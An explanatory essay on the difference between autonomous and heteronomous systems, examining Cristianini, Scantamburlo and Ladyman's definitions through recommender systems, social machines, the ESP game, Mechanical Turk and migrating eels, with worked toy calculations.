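# Autonomous and heteronomous systems: choosing one's own actions under goals set by others

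## Social machines, recommender systems and two questions about control

An autonomous system chooses its own actions, while a heteronomous system carries out actions chosen by someone or something outside it. Researchers apply both terms to robots, software and *social machines*, which are systems in which people and technical parts perform a task together. The difficult cases are systems that choose their own actions but serve a goal they did not choose.

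The video site YouTube is such a case. When a user finishes a video about baking bread, the site might suggest a lesson on sharpening knives. The company decided what its suggestions should aim for, but no employee selected that lesson for that user. YouTube (2012) announced a change in this aim on its blog for video makers on 6 September of that year. It explained that it had previously designed its search results and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. Over the past few months it had changed them to favour videos that increased viewing time, including time spent on the videos watched after the suggested one. Because the length of the whole session mattered, video makers would gain nothing by shortening their videos so that more viewers reached the end. The company reported that viewing time rose immediately, though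 it gave no figures. Such a decision affects much of what people watch on the site. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a post excerpted in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations drive more viewing than channel subscriptions or search.

In a video recommender system, the questions of who chooses the action and who sets the goal have different answers. The software chooses which video a user sees next, using its record of what that user and many others have watched, but the company set the goal. Similarly, a taxi passenger names the address and the driver picks the streets. If the passenger insists on calling out every turn, the driver no longer chooses the streets either.

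Nello Cristianini and Teresa Scantamburlo, who work on artificial intelligence, and the philosopher James Ladyman argue that a system's autonomy depends on whether it chooses its own actions. They think a goal that comes from outside need not make a system less autonomous, and they count recommender systems as autonomous. By "system" they mean the software together with its users, which is why their argument starts with social machines.

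### Social machines

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, gave the term "social machine" its modern sense in *Weaving the Web* (1999), which he wrote with Mark Fischetti. They imagined processes on the Web in which "the people do the creative work and the machine does the administration", and they expected the public to invent new ones. Hendler and Berners-Lee (2009), in *From the Semantic Web to social machines*, gave Wikipedia, blogs and Facebook as early examples. On Wikipedia, software stores the pages while a social system of editors looks after their quality, and certain users can lock a page when a dispute gets out of hand. Hendler and Berners-Lee thought all of these examples were limited, largely because each worked in isolation, and they wanted tools with which communities could build and share their own social machines.

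In *Social Machines* (2014), Smart and Shadbolt called the division of labour in the 1999 wording overly restrictive. They argued that people and technology must make complementary contributions to some larger process, but that it does not matter which does the creative part. Their example was Galaxy Zoo, a website that depends on volunteers to sort galaxies into types. They still thought active participation was critical, and observed that researchers do not seem to use the term "social machines" for systems in which people only browse or consume content.

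In *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines* (2019), Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues report the results of a six-year British research programme on the subject. They treat "machine" as a metaphor. They insist that people in a social machine are participants, not components, because they drive the interaction, may turn the machine to new uses and can generally leave. A social machine need not use computers. The Oxford English Dictionary qualifies because its makers, from 1857 onwards, asked volunteers for examples of how people used words. The participants' intentions also need not match the purpose of the whole. In the opening chapter, *Characterising Social Machines*, they decline to fix a definition because they consider the concept and its surroundings too fluid for one to help.

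Many websites have used reCAPTCHA, a test in which visitors prove that they are human by deciphering an unclear piece of text. Google uses the answers to read text that its computers cannot, and few of the visitors know this. Shadbolt and colleagues place such systems in the lowest of three classes of social machine. They conclude that little is gained by studying such systems as social machines, because the people in them hardly communicate with one another.

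*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) treats a recommender system as a much more central example of a social machine, even though its users mostly watch, and watch alone, which would seem to put it in that lowest class. The paper defines a machine as something with several parts, each with a definite function, which interact in a specific way to perform a task. The parts can be made of anything, and in a social machine some of them are people. This definition covers the moving assembly line, where workers do whatever engineers cannot easily automate, and where it makes no difference who performs an operation as long as the timing and the result stay the same. It also covers bureaucracies such as a post office or a bank, where rules and forms coordinate clerks who may not know what the whole organisation is doing. People can even take part without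 knowing it, as YouTube's users do when they produce high-quality information about videos simply by using the site.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo also use the word "participant", but they treat participants as parts of a machine, which Shadbolt and colleagues deny they are. This is partly because their purposes differ. Shadbolt and colleagues want to help people build cooperative enterprises, so they put communication among members first. Cristianini and Scantamburlo were worried about proposals to govern whole societies by algorithm, so the relevant case for them is a system whose members have no say in its behaviour. Still, there is a good argument for including the viewer even on Smart and Shadbolt's terms. They had in mind people who consume content "without contributing anything in return". Someone who watches a video on YouTube does contribute a record of having watched it, and without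 such records the site could not personalise its suggestions.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo also distinguish two ways of designing a social machine. In top-down design, participants follow instructions, as workers do on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks such as tagging photographs. In bottom-up design, people pursue their own aims, while the designer constrains their actions so that the combined result serves the goal of the whole. Recommender systems are closer to bottom-up design.

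### How a recommender system works

A recommender system selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. It starts with a log of behaviour. YouTube says its main signals include the videos a user has watched, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, clicks on "Not interested" and answers to satisfaction surveys. Users provide much of this information without effort, and engineers call it implicit feedback. For example, watching a video to the end counts in its favour, even though the viewer never rated it.

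Collaborative filtering turns the log into predictions by assuming that people who have liked the same things before will do so again. YouTube says it compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers to find other things to suggest. An example with three invented users and five invented videos shows the arithmetic.

| | Bread | Sourdough | Knives | Chess openings | Chess endgames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
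| Ana | watched | watched | | | |
| Ben | watched | watched | watched | | |
| Chloe | watched | | | watched | watched |

Cosine similarity, a common measure, is the number of videos two users have both watched, divided by √(*m* × *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of videos each has watched. Ana has watched two videos and Ben three, and they share two, so their similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Ana and Chloe share only one, which gives 1/√6, or about 0.41. The score of a video Ana has not seen is the sum of her similarities to the users who have watched it. The knife video scores 0.82 and each chess video 0.41, so the system suggests the knife video to Ana next. The calculation uses only the record of who watched what, and no information about bread, knives or chess.

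Working systems replace the table with statistical models that represent each user and item as a long list of numbers, but they still depend on other people's behaviour, as well as the user's own. If someone turns off their watch history and has little earlier history, YouTube's home page shows them a search bar and a menu but no recommendations.

With millions of items in the catalogue, a careful prediction for every item on every visit would take too much computation, so large recommenders commonly work in stages. First, candidate selection uses a fast, rough method, often collaborative filtering, to cut the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred items. Then, in the scoring stage, a slower model uses more detail to predict what this user would do with each candidate. YouTube mentions the device, the time of day and past habits as examples of this detail.

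The company's decision about watch time takes effect in scoring. Engineers build the model to predict or increase some measurable quantity, the *training objective*. Suppose one candidate has a 30% chance of getting a click and then holds the viewer for one minute on average, while another has a 10% chance and holds the viewer for eight. The first ranks higher if the objective is clicks (0.30 against 0.10), but the second ranks higher if it is watch time (0.8 expected minutes against 0.3). Changing the objective reverses the order without anyone judging either video. Real scores draw on more than clicks and watch time. YouTube groups its measures of a video's performance under appeal (whether viewers choose to watch it), engagement (how long they stay) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and surveys).

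In the last stage, the system puts the videos in their final order. It may drop videos the user has already seen, spread the topics out, or apply rules that staff have written, such as YouTube's policy of recommending videos less often if they come close to breaking its guidelines.

Each user action is then added to the log. Suppose Ana ignores the knife video and clicks on chess openings further down the list. She has now watched three videos and shares two of them with Ben and two with Chloe, so her similarity to each is 0.67, and the knife video ties with chess endgames for her next suggestion. Without Ana knowing it, her click also changes Chloe's suggestions. Chloe has never watched the sourdough video, but Ana and Ben have, and its score for Chloe rises from 0.74 to 1.00 because Ana now resembles her more. In a working system, the new entries go into the next round of training, and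 the retrained model produces the suggestions that shape the following day's log. Past selections therefore influence later ones. The log records how people reacted to what the system showed them, but contains much less information about how they would have reacted to everything else.

This loop makes it hard to predict what any one user will see. YouTube says its system has no "recipe book" and learns every day from more than 80 billion signals, so publishing a formula would not be enough to explain its recommendations. The company has an interest in making this argument, which also excuses it from publishing a formula, but the toy example supports it. Someone who knew the cosine rule could not work out Ana's next suggestion without knowing what Ben and Chloe had watched.

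### Where the two words come from

"Autonomous" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law, and "heteronomous" from *heteros*, other, and *nomos*. The Greeks called a city autonomous if it lived under its own laws. Immanuel Kant made the contrast central to ethics in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A will is autonomous when it acts on a moral law that it gives itself through reason, and heteronomous when it takes its law from anything else, including the person's own desires as well as other people's orders. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only because cheating would drive customers away is acting heteronomously, even though nobody is telling him what to do. Kant's accounts of human dignity and of holding people responsible for their actions both rest on autonomy.

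The technical use of "autonomous" keeps the contrast between an internal and an external source but drops the moral claim. Calling a recommender system autonomous does not imply that it has dignity, deserves blame or can reflect on what it ought to do. Cristianini and his colleagues ask where the action comes from, whereas Kant asked where the law comes from, which is closer to asking who sets the goal. A reader with Kant in mind will therefore find it odd to call a system autonomous when a company has set its goal.

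## How autonomous and heteronomous agents are defined

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman reworded their definition of autonomy between drafts, and some of the changes affect which systems qualify as autonomous. The final version, in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021), starts with the word "agent", which they apply to organisms, artefacts and organisations.

### The definitions clause by clause

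An agent is "any system that can choose among multiple actions on the environment". At least one variable in the environment must also depend on the choice, though the choice may only change the probabilities of its values. A shop's automatic door is an agent because it can open or stay shut, and whether a customer gets in depends on which it does. The sign above the door is not an agent because it has only one possible action.

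An agent is autonomous if it chooses its actions "by itself", which requires two conditions. The agent's internal processes and states must determine its choices, and they must do so in a way that depends on its current and previous interactions with the environment. A door that a receptionist opens with a button fails the first condition. A door with a built-in timer, which opens at nine and shuts at five, meets the first condition but fails the second, because nothing that happens in the street affects it. A door with a motion sensor meets both.

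An agent is heteronomous if it is not autonomous and an external controller or process chooses its actions. Since this definition also has two conditions, some agents are neither autonomous nor heteronomous. For example, a door that opens and shuts according to random numbers generated inside it is neither, because no outsider chooses its actions and they do not depend on its surroundings. Showing that no outsider chooses a system's actions is therefore not enough to prove that the system is autonomous. This gap between the definitions hardly matters for recommender systems, which clearly respond to what their users do.

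Cristianini and colleagues say that an agent senses its environment if a variable in its internal state can be coupled with a variable outside, and the agent uses that internal variable to work out what to do. For example, a steel door expands slightly on a hot day, so its width is coupled with the temperature, but the door does not sense the heat unless the change in width affects whether it opens.

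### The definitions in symbols

The authors define these terms in words only, but symbols make the contrast easier to see. Let *o*ₜ be what an agent observes at time *t*, *s*ₜ its internal state and *a*ₜ its action. An autonomous agent works like this:

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ)

The function *f* updates the state with each new observation, and the function π picks an action. Each state depends on the one before, so *s*ₜ carries whatever the agent has kept of its history. If chance plays a part, π gives a probability for each action instead of a single action. For a heteronomous agent there is only

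*a*ₜ = *c*ₜ

where *c*ₜ is a signal from a controller that names the action.

The equations for the autonomous agent follow a standard view of agents in artificial intelligence. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* treats an agent as a black box that chooses its actions based on its belief state (roughly, what it has retained about the world) and the stimuli it receives. The chapter's examples of agents range from a simple thermostat to society.

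Even a thermostat's behaviour can depend on its history. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19°C, turns it off above 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. At 20°C, the current reading alone does not determine what the thermostat does. If the room has been warming up from 18°C, the heating stays on, and if it has been cooling down from 22°C, the heating stays off. The internal state *s*ₜ is just whether the heating is on, which depends on earlier temperatures.

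The equations alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent. If we treat the receptionist's button as part of the door's environment, *o*ₜ records whether someone is pressing the button, π is the rule "open if pressed", and the door satisfies the equations for an autonomous agent. Conversely, we can treat the automatic door as heteronomous, because a child who discovers the motion sensor can open the door at will by waving, using the sensor reading as a command.

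The difference is the input's purpose. The receptionist sends a signal that stands for an action in order to get that action, whereas the motion sensor normally reports a fact about the doorway, which a rule in the door turns into an action. Classifying an agent therefore requires some knowledge of what is outside it, including whether anyone is choosing its inputs for their effects. A large recommender system is more clearly autonomous than an automatic door, because anyone can work the door by waving, while a single viewer supplies only a tiny part of the log from which YouTube's system learns.

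### How the wording changed

In a 2019 draft of their paper on governing societies by algorithm, Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote that a system is autonomous when it acts under its own control, which they explained as being "driven by some intrinsic goals". The draft counts thermostats and recommender systems as autonomous, although a householder sets a thermostat's target temperature and a company sets a recommender system's training objective. "Intrinsic" must therefore mean that the goal is built into the system, wherever it came from.

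Even on that reading, the 2019 wording excludes systems that respond to their surroundings without pursuing anything, which the 2021 definition admits. A fountain that changes colour according to the sounds around it might be an example. When the paper appeared in a journal, Cristianini and Scantamburlo dropped the reference to intrinsic goals and made goal-driven systems a special class of autonomous ones. I think this was the most important change, because it let them settle whether a system is autonomous before asking what its goal is.

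The 2019 draft gives the assembly line as an example of a system that is not autonomous, because it cannot react to changes in its environment without new instructions from outside. That reason has little to do with goals, and it fits the later definition, which has a condition about interactions, better than the definition it was meant to illustrate.

That later definition first appears, almost word for word, in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a preprint (a paper shared before journal publication) by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo. The preprint cites the 2019 paper as under review, so the two texts probably date from about the same time. In the preprint, an agent only has to be able to act on its environment, but the 2021 article requires that it can choose among actions. This makes it unclear in what sense a heteronomous agent can choose if someone else chooses its actions.

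A clerk who follows orders can clearly choose, since the clerk could do otherwise. The preprint calls an excavator heteronomous because it needs a driver, but an excavator cannot choose in this sense. On a strict reading of "can choose", it would therefore not be an agent, and so would be neither autonomous nor heteronomous. That reading would leave hardly any machines heteronomous, so a more sensible one is that several actions are open to the system, whoever selects among them.

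The preprint also describes heteronomous agents as executing a script of instructions from an external controller. Unlike live commands, a script can be written in advance, so the controller can leave before it runs. Under this description, the timer door is heteronomous if a shop manager has set its hours, because it is executing her script. But the description could cover far too much, since every computer program is a list of instructions that somebody outside the computer wrote. A recommender system avoids counting as heteronomous only if its program tells it how to choose and leaves the choice open, and instructions of the form "if this happens, do that" make it hard to tell whether a program does this.

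The published article leaves out the script and adds "or process", so that "an external controller (or process)" chooses a heteronomous agent's actions. The article does not explain the addition, which most likely covers cases in which no individual gives the orders. The preprint's example of a heteronomous agent was an assembly-line worker following precise instructions, whereas the article's is a bureaucracy worker who always performs the same actions as directed, without regard for the overall outcome. If office procedure determines each of this worker's actions, no superior needs to choose them.

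"Process" is a broad word, though, and the addition makes sense only if the process picks out the action itself, as an office procedure picks out the next form to fill in. The cooling of a room is an external process that causes a thermostat to turn the heating on, but it only supplies information, and the thermostat's own rule picks out the action. If causing an action were the same as choosing it, every agent that responded to its environment would have its actions chosen from outside, although responding to the environment is part of what makes an agent autonomous.

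The bureaucrat is also a slightly misleading example, because the definition doesn't require a worker to repeat the same actions or disregard outcomes. A clerk would be just as heteronomous if her manager dictated different tasks every hour, or if she cared a great deal about the results but did exactly as she was told.

The examples of autonomous agents changed too. The preprint lists cells, plants and software agents, then gives thermostats, satnavs and automatic doors as simple cases. Where the article defines the term, its examples are software agents that respond to the specific situation, such as a personalised video recommendation portal. Both texts also count migrating eels as autonomous, but the article drops the simple devices. Thermostats and automatic doors still qualify because the definition of "autonomous" stayed the same. Without these examples, a reader who sees the word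 applied to a video portal may suppose that an agent must learn and have a huge number of users to count as autonomous.

One sentence in the preprint seems to make choosing goals part of the definition. Cristianini and colleagues write that autonomous systems choose their own actions and that heteronomous systems cannot, then add "but goals are not chosen". If these last words apply only to heteronomous systems, they imply that autonomous systems choose their goals. But elsewhere they say that autonomous participants receive their goals and choose only what to do about them. They also say twice that a system is no less autonomous when a designer chooses its goal, because autonomy is a matter of choosing actions. They cannot mean that nobody chooses the goals either, since they allow that a designer may.

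The most plausible reading is that neither kind of system needs to choose its goal. On this reading, the "but" means that the contrast between the two kinds covers actions but not goals. "Needs" is the right word because the authors leave open where a system's goal comes from, writing that designers set the goals "hopefully but not necessarily". The puzzling sentence does not appear in the published article.

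### Three tests of autonomy

When the authors turn from agents in general to social machines, they use "autonomous" in ways that go beyond the definition. Their remarks contain three separate tests:

- **Own choice:** the system's internal processes choose its actions in response to its environment. This is the definition itself.
- **No controlling participant:** none of the people in the system can determine what the whole system does. Cristianini and Scantamburlo state this as a requirement and say that the system would otherwise not be autonomous.
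- **No outside control:** no other system controls it. The preprint describes many social machines as autonomous in this sense, and Cristianini and colleagues add "including its designer" in the published article.

The last addition makes the test much harder to pass, because the designer is often best placed to control a system. The tests can give very different results for three thermostats that all switch the heating by the same rule and differ only in who has power over them.

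| Thermostat | Own choice | No controlling participant | No outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed unit, set in the factory | Pass | Pass, as it has no participants | Doubtful, as the designer fixed every response |
| Unit with a dial in a family's hall | Pass | Fail, if the family are participants | Fail, if the family are outsiders |
| Unit that a landlord can override but never has | Pass | Pass, if the landlord is an outsider | Fail, if unused power counts as control |

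The sealed thermostat is a doubtful case because "control" could mean intervening while a system runs or fixing its behaviour in advance. Its designer never intervenes after it leaves the factory, but anyone who has read the design can predict what it will do at any temperature. Cristianini and Scantamburlo say that the designers of an autonomous social machine do not fix its behaviour in advance. A sealed thermostat would not meet that standard, although they count thermostats as autonomous systems.

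When someone turns the thermostat's dial, the result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is a social machine made up of the heating and the family, that person is a participant who determines what it does. If the system is only the thermostat, the person is an outside controller. The thermostat fails one of the tests in either case, although it switches the heating in the same way.

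The test about participants does not follow from the definition. People who belong to a system are among its internal parts, so a system in which one person makes all the decisions still chooses its own actions. In line with this, the preprint counts an excavator together with its driver as autonomous, but the requirement in the 2019 paper would rule that pair out. That requirement may also explain why Cristianini and Scantamburlo hesitated over Wikipedia, which they called a kind of hybrid. Its editors continually debate and revise the rules that guide their behaviour, so they have some power over the whole. If the test is whether a system chooses its own actions, those debates are part of how Wikipedia works.

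According to the preprint, a group of determined participants can coordinate to hijack a badly designed system, as spammers try to do with search engines, and the hijacked system loses its autonomy. This does not obviously follow from the preprint's own definition. The spammers may be participants, in which case the system's parts are still choosing its actions, only with a different result. The objection to hijacking seems to be that a few people have gained power over everyone else. That is a good reason to worry about hijacking, but it is a separate issue from whether the system chooses its own actions.

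For YouTube, the three tests are easy to confuse because the system seems to pass them all. Software selects the videos, no single viewer can steer the whole system, and no employee picks each suggestion. But a company can control such a system without choosing individual videos, and YouTube's switch from views to viewing time in 2012 is evidence that it had a good deal of control. Only the test of whether a system chooses its own actions appears in the definition, so that test should decide whether the system is autonomous. Claims that nobody controls it, from inside or outside, need separate evidence.

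## Classifying the people in a social machine and the machine as a whole

A factory can adapt to its market while the people inside it do exactly as they are told. Cristianini and colleagues describe such cases by applying the words "autonomous" and "heteronomous" both to the participants in a social machine (the participant level) and to the machine as a whole (the system level), which gives four combinations.

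| | Heteronomous whole | Autonomous whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Heteronomous participants** | Mechanical Turk, assembly line | Warehouse whose software directs the staff |
| **Autonomous participants** | Image-labelling game whose pictures a customer chooses | YouTube, image-labelling game that manages its own pictures, most committees, arguably Wikipedia |

In their own worked examples, the authors give the people and the machine as a whole the same label. The other two entries adapt systems that the authors mention but don't classify this way.

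### Mechanical Turk and the crowdsourcing compiler

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a customer posts a task with instructions, a time limit and a price, and may require workers to pass a test first. Someone who wants labels for a million photographs can split the job into small tasks and pay many people to do them. The workers often have little idea how the customer will use their work or who else is involved. Cristianini and colleagues call the workers heteronomous because the instructions specify their actions, and the machine as a whole heteronomous because a customer specifies what it does. The assembly line belongs in the same category, since both the workers and the line depend on instructions.

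Somebody has to turn the customer's large job into small ones. A compiler does something similar when it translates a programmer's code into elementary operations that the hardware can carry out. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, imagined a "crowdsourcing compiler" that would do this for a workforce of people and machines. The programmer would specify the system's goals, and the compiler would work out which parts of the job to give to people, whether to motivate them with payment, recognition or entertainment, and how to combine their contributions.

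Chen and colleagues called such a compiler a "blue sky" proposal and thought a fully general version might be unattainable, but Cristianini and colleagues write as though it already ran Mechanical Turk. Chen and colleagues named some first steps towards it, including AutoMan, which lets a program call on human workers almost as easily as on one of its own functions. They also noticed that successful crowdsourcing mostly involved jobs that split into tiny pieces and needed little coordination, but they did not know whether this was a limit of the method or whether people had started with the easiest work.

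Mechanical Turk workers seem autonomous, though, because they decide which tasks to accept. One reply is that they follow instructions once they have accepted a task, just as people on an assembly line chose the job but have no say in what happens on the line. This reply is weaker for Mechanical Turk, because a factory worker may choose a job only once in several years, while a Mechanical Turk worker chooses every small task. These choices also affect the system, since a task that nobody accepts does not get done.

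It is more accurate to classify the worker's decisions separately. Workers are autonomous when they select tasks, and how heteronomous they are afterwards depends on the instructions. Copying a number from a receipt leaves the worker almost no choice, but tagging a photograph usually lets the worker choose the words. The objection is weaker at the system level, because customers still decide what the work is, regardless of who does it.

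### The ESP game

Players of the ESP game label photographs although nobody asks them to. As von Ahn and Dabbish explained in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), the game pairs two strangers at random over the internet and shows them the same picture, but they cannot communicate or see each other's guesses. Each types words until both have typed the same one, and then the next picture appears. They score points for every match and a large bonus for matching on 15 pictures within two and a half minutes.

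The game's only instruction is to "think like each other". But the picture is all the players have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it. If one player tries "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other tries "handbag" and then "purse", they match on "purse", which becomes a label for the picture.

The next pair to see that picture cannot use "purse", because the game turns words that earlier pairs agreed on into taboo words and displays up to six of them. This pushes later pairs towards more specific labels. When pairs repeatedly give up on a picture, the game removes it for several months.

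Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. More than 80% of them played on more than one date, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each.

Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels in three ways. First, they searched the collection for ten labels picked at random, and every picture they retrieved suited the label. They then asked 15 people who had not played to describe each of 20 pictures in six words. For every picture, the three words that these people used most often were among the game's labels, and at least five of the game's six labels appeared in somebody's description. Finally, they asked another 15 people to judge the labels. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of a picture's six labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

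These are good results, although 20 pictures is a small sample. All 20 already had more than five labels, so the sample may have left out pictures that players found hard to agree on.

An accurate label can also be of little use. According to *Rethinking the ESP Game*, the scoring encourages players to type obvious words, which a statistical model can often predict from the labels a picture already has. The paper describes a program that uses such a model to play the game without looking at the pictures.

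The claim that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month was a projection from a trial of the game. Cristianini and Scantamburlo later wrote that von Ahn and Dabbish "found" this, and Cristianini and colleagues attributed the figure to experiments. In the trial, a pair of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people (2,500 pairs) playing around the clock would produce about 14 million labels a day, enough in 31 days to give one label to each of the 425 million images that Google then indexed.

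Von Ahn and Dabbish thought this was a reasonable estimate, because they had counted more than 100,000 people at once on each of three popular game sites. But their actual players produced about 10,000 labels a day, a rate at which the same job would take more than a century. In a later talk at Google, von Ahn estimated that it would take two months, still with a hypothetical 5,000 simultaneous players, according to Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help*.

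The game's players are autonomous because they choose their own words to score points. Cristianini and colleagues are more cautious about the system as a whole, which they say "can be made autonomous very easily". For example, it would be autonomous if it selected players and pictures to label as many photographs as possible.

The 2003 version arguably qualified already. It drew its pictures at random from the Web, but earlier games determined each picture's taboo words and when it was retired. If a customer had instead picked every picture and decided when it had enough labels, the game would have been a heteronomous whole with autonomous participants, by the standard that makes Mechanical Turk heteronomous, though the players might not have noticed any difference.

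### Rules instead of instructions

The ESP game works because its rules make typing accurate words the best way to score. *Mechanism design* is the study of how to choose such rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. It is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of situations where the outcome of one person's choice depends on what others do.

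Suppose, for example, that a seller wants her clock to go to whoever values it most, but does not know what it is worth to anyone. It is worth £100 to Dina, £80 to Emil and £50 to Farah. If the seller asked them, each could exaggerate. Instead, she holds a sealed-bid auction and announces that the highest bidder will win but pay only the second-highest bid.

If everyone bids what the clock is worth to them, Dina wins, pays £80 and is £20 better off. She would still pay £80 if she bid £90, and she would lose the clock if she bid £70. Emil could win by bidding £110, but he would then pay £100 for something worth £80 to him.

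The same reasoning holds for any numbers. If the clock is worth *v* to a bidder and the highest rival bid is *m*, the bidder gains *v* − *m* by winning. The bidder therefore wants to win when *v* is greater than *m* and to lose when it is smaller. Bidding *v* ensures this, whatever the others do. So the clock goes to the person who values it most, although the seller never told anyone what to bid.

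Cristianini and colleagues give eBay's auctions as an example of mechanism design, but say that designers rarely use it explicitly to produce the behaviour of a whole system. Unlike the seller in an auction, a video site's designers cannot prove in advance what their rules will lead to. The researchers compare YouTube's users to ants, which coordinate by leaving marks in their surroundings that affect what other ants do next, a process biologists call *stigmergy*. On YouTube, the marks are records of what people watched. The users and the system are both autonomous, but Cristianini and colleagues consider it an open problem how to control a swarm through the rules its members follow.

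The members of a committee are autonomous because they receive a goal and decide for themselves what to do about it. Cristianini and colleagues classify only the members, but the committee as a whole is normally autonomous too, if the members' votes settle what it does. If a minister dictates its conclusions, the committee as a whole is heteronomous, even if its members argue freely beforehand.

Wikipedia is harder to place, but under the definition of autonomy it belongs with YouTube. Its editors work under detailed rules, such as a requirement to write neutrally, but they still choose what to write, and the encyclopaedia changes through processes of its own. Cristianini and Scantamburlo called Wikipedia a hybrid partly because the editors' behaviour does not come from incentives that serve a goal of the system. That is a reason to doubt whether Wikipedia has a single goal, but it does not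 affect either of these points.

### People directed by software

The remaining combination is a system that chooses its own actions while the people in it follow orders. Cristianini and colleagues suggest that heteronomous participants might produce coordinated behaviour without a central controller. Their example is "boids", simulated birds that Craig Reynolds described in 1987. The boids move much like a real flock when each one follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of its neighbours and stay close to the flock.

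Boids are a poor example of heteronomy. A boid responds to its neighbours by built-in rules, just as a thermostat responds to the temperature, so it is autonomous by the paper's own definition, even though Reynolds wrote the rules.

A better candidate is a warehouse in which software reads incoming orders, checks the stock and tells each worker which shelf to visit and what to take. Cristianini and Scantamburlo mention an Amazon wristband that tracks a worker's hands by ultrasound and vibrates when a hand points in the wrong direction. If a worker wore such a device and obeyed it, the software would be choosing even her hand movements.

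The worker would clearly be heteronomous, but the warehouse as a whole would not be. Its software responds to orders and stock levels without anyone outside choosing each step. The software is external to the worker but internal to the warehouse, so the same instruction can be a command to her and part of the warehouse's own choice. Customers decide which goods leave the building, but unlike customers on Mechanical Turk, they don't write instructions for the workers.

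A crowdsourcing compiler, if built, would fit this combination too. Cristianini and colleagues see it as a way for a human coordinator to control the whole, which would be right if it only translated instructions, as ordinary compilers do. But the version that Chen and colleagues imagined would start from a goal and decide how to divide the work. If it also learned which workers were good at which tasks and reassigned them accordingly, it would be choosing the workers' tasks in response to experience. The whole could then change from heteronomous to autonomous while the workers did much the same tasks as before.

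Drivers for ride-hailing apps fit less well. They carry out trips that software requests, but they can turn a request down, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo mention drivers who might refuse short rides for their own convenience. Apps such as Uber and Lyft record how often drivers accept and cancel trips, and these rates can affect rewards and penalties. Some on-demand apps even temporarily deactivate a worker's profile.

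Such penalties are closer to auction rules than to instructions, because they change the consequences of a choice but leave the choice to the driver. That puts many drivers in the same cell as YouTube's users. But if refusing a trip is penalized so heavily that drivers never do it, the request is in practice an order, and they are closer to the warehouse worker. Classifying real drivers would require figures on how often they refuse and what happens to them when they do, which neither paper gives.

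### When participants coordinate

Users of a recommender system can also work together to influence what it shows. In the invented example of Ana, who had watched two videos about baking, two other users could determine her next suggestion. Suppose they each watch both of her videos and then an advertisement for a fraudulent investment. Each has a similarity to Ana of 0.82, so the advertisement scores 1.63 for her and ranks above the knife video, which scores 0.82.

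Cristianini and colleagues treat such hijacking as a sign of poor design and say it does not change their theoretical point. They list several defences, including random matching, anonymity and trust scores for participants. The ESP game used random matching and anonymity. Its players could agree to type "a" for every picture, but if 2% of them did so, random matching would pair two cheats in only about one game in 2,500.

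Random matching alone would not stop a large enough group of cheats. If half the players joined, a quarter of all pairs would consist of two cheats. Von Ahn and Dabbish also planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time that pairs took to agree. They would then pair the cheats with recordings of earlier games, whose players had not typed "a" for every picture.

A successful hijacking may determine only some of a system's actions. This is a better reply than blaming every hijacking on poor design, which would make it impossible to disprove the claim that participants cannot control a well-designed system. The people who pushed the advertisement used their viewing records as a command, like the child who waved at the automatic door. If they were outsiders who opened accounts for that purpose, this one suggestion was heteronomous, but the system still chose others from the habits of its ordinary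 users. If they were regular users, the choice still came from within the system.

The strength of hijacking as a reason not to call YouTube autonomous therefore depends on how many of its suggestions outsiders determine. Cristianini and colleagues do not estimate that number.

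## Whether an agent with a goal set from outside can be autonomous

YouTube's choice of goal affects all of its suggestions, though spammers can determine some of them. Cristianini and colleagues say that a goal set by an outside designer "does not necessarily reduce" an agent's autonomy, supporting this with an example about eels.

### The eel argument

American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, a region of the North Atlantic, but each eel chooses its movements according to its own situation. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

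1. An agent is autonomous if its internal processes choose its actions in response to its environment.
2. No eel chose the Sargasso Sea as its destination.
3. Each eel chooses its own movements on the way there.
4. An agent can therefore be autonomous even though something else fixed its goal, and that something else may be a designer.

The argument depends mostly on the definition in step 1. That definition does not mention goals, so anyone who accepts it hardly needs the example of the eels, and anyone who thinks autonomy includes choosing one's goals will reject it. The eels are still a reason not to reject it too quickly. If a goal from outside ruled out autonomy, no wild animal would be autonomous, since no animal chose to want food or a mate.

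But the word "reduce" fits badly with a definition under which an agent is either autonomous or not. The claim has to be that an outside goal doesn't change whether an agent is autonomous.

Eels also differ from recommender systems because evolution has no intentions, whereas a company sets a goal to get something it wants. A company can also change a recommender's goal quickly, while nobody can change where next year's eels migrate. YouTube switched its recommendations from maximizing views to maximizing viewing time within a few months.

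Dogs let us consider these differences one at a time. Breeders produced retrievers to fetch shot birds. A retriever crossing a marsh still picks its own route, and it seems no less autonomous than a wolf doing the same, so the breeders' intentions do not appear to matter. A detection dog also chooses where to sniff, but its handler can train it to search for drugs this year and explosives the next, so what it will search for in the future depends on the handler.

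A recommender system is more like the detection dog than the eel, because someone else still controls its goal. The eel example supports the claim that an agent can be autonomous with a goal that nobody chose and nobody can change, but it does not settle whether an agent can be autonomous while someone else controls its goal.

### Freedom over means and freedom over goals

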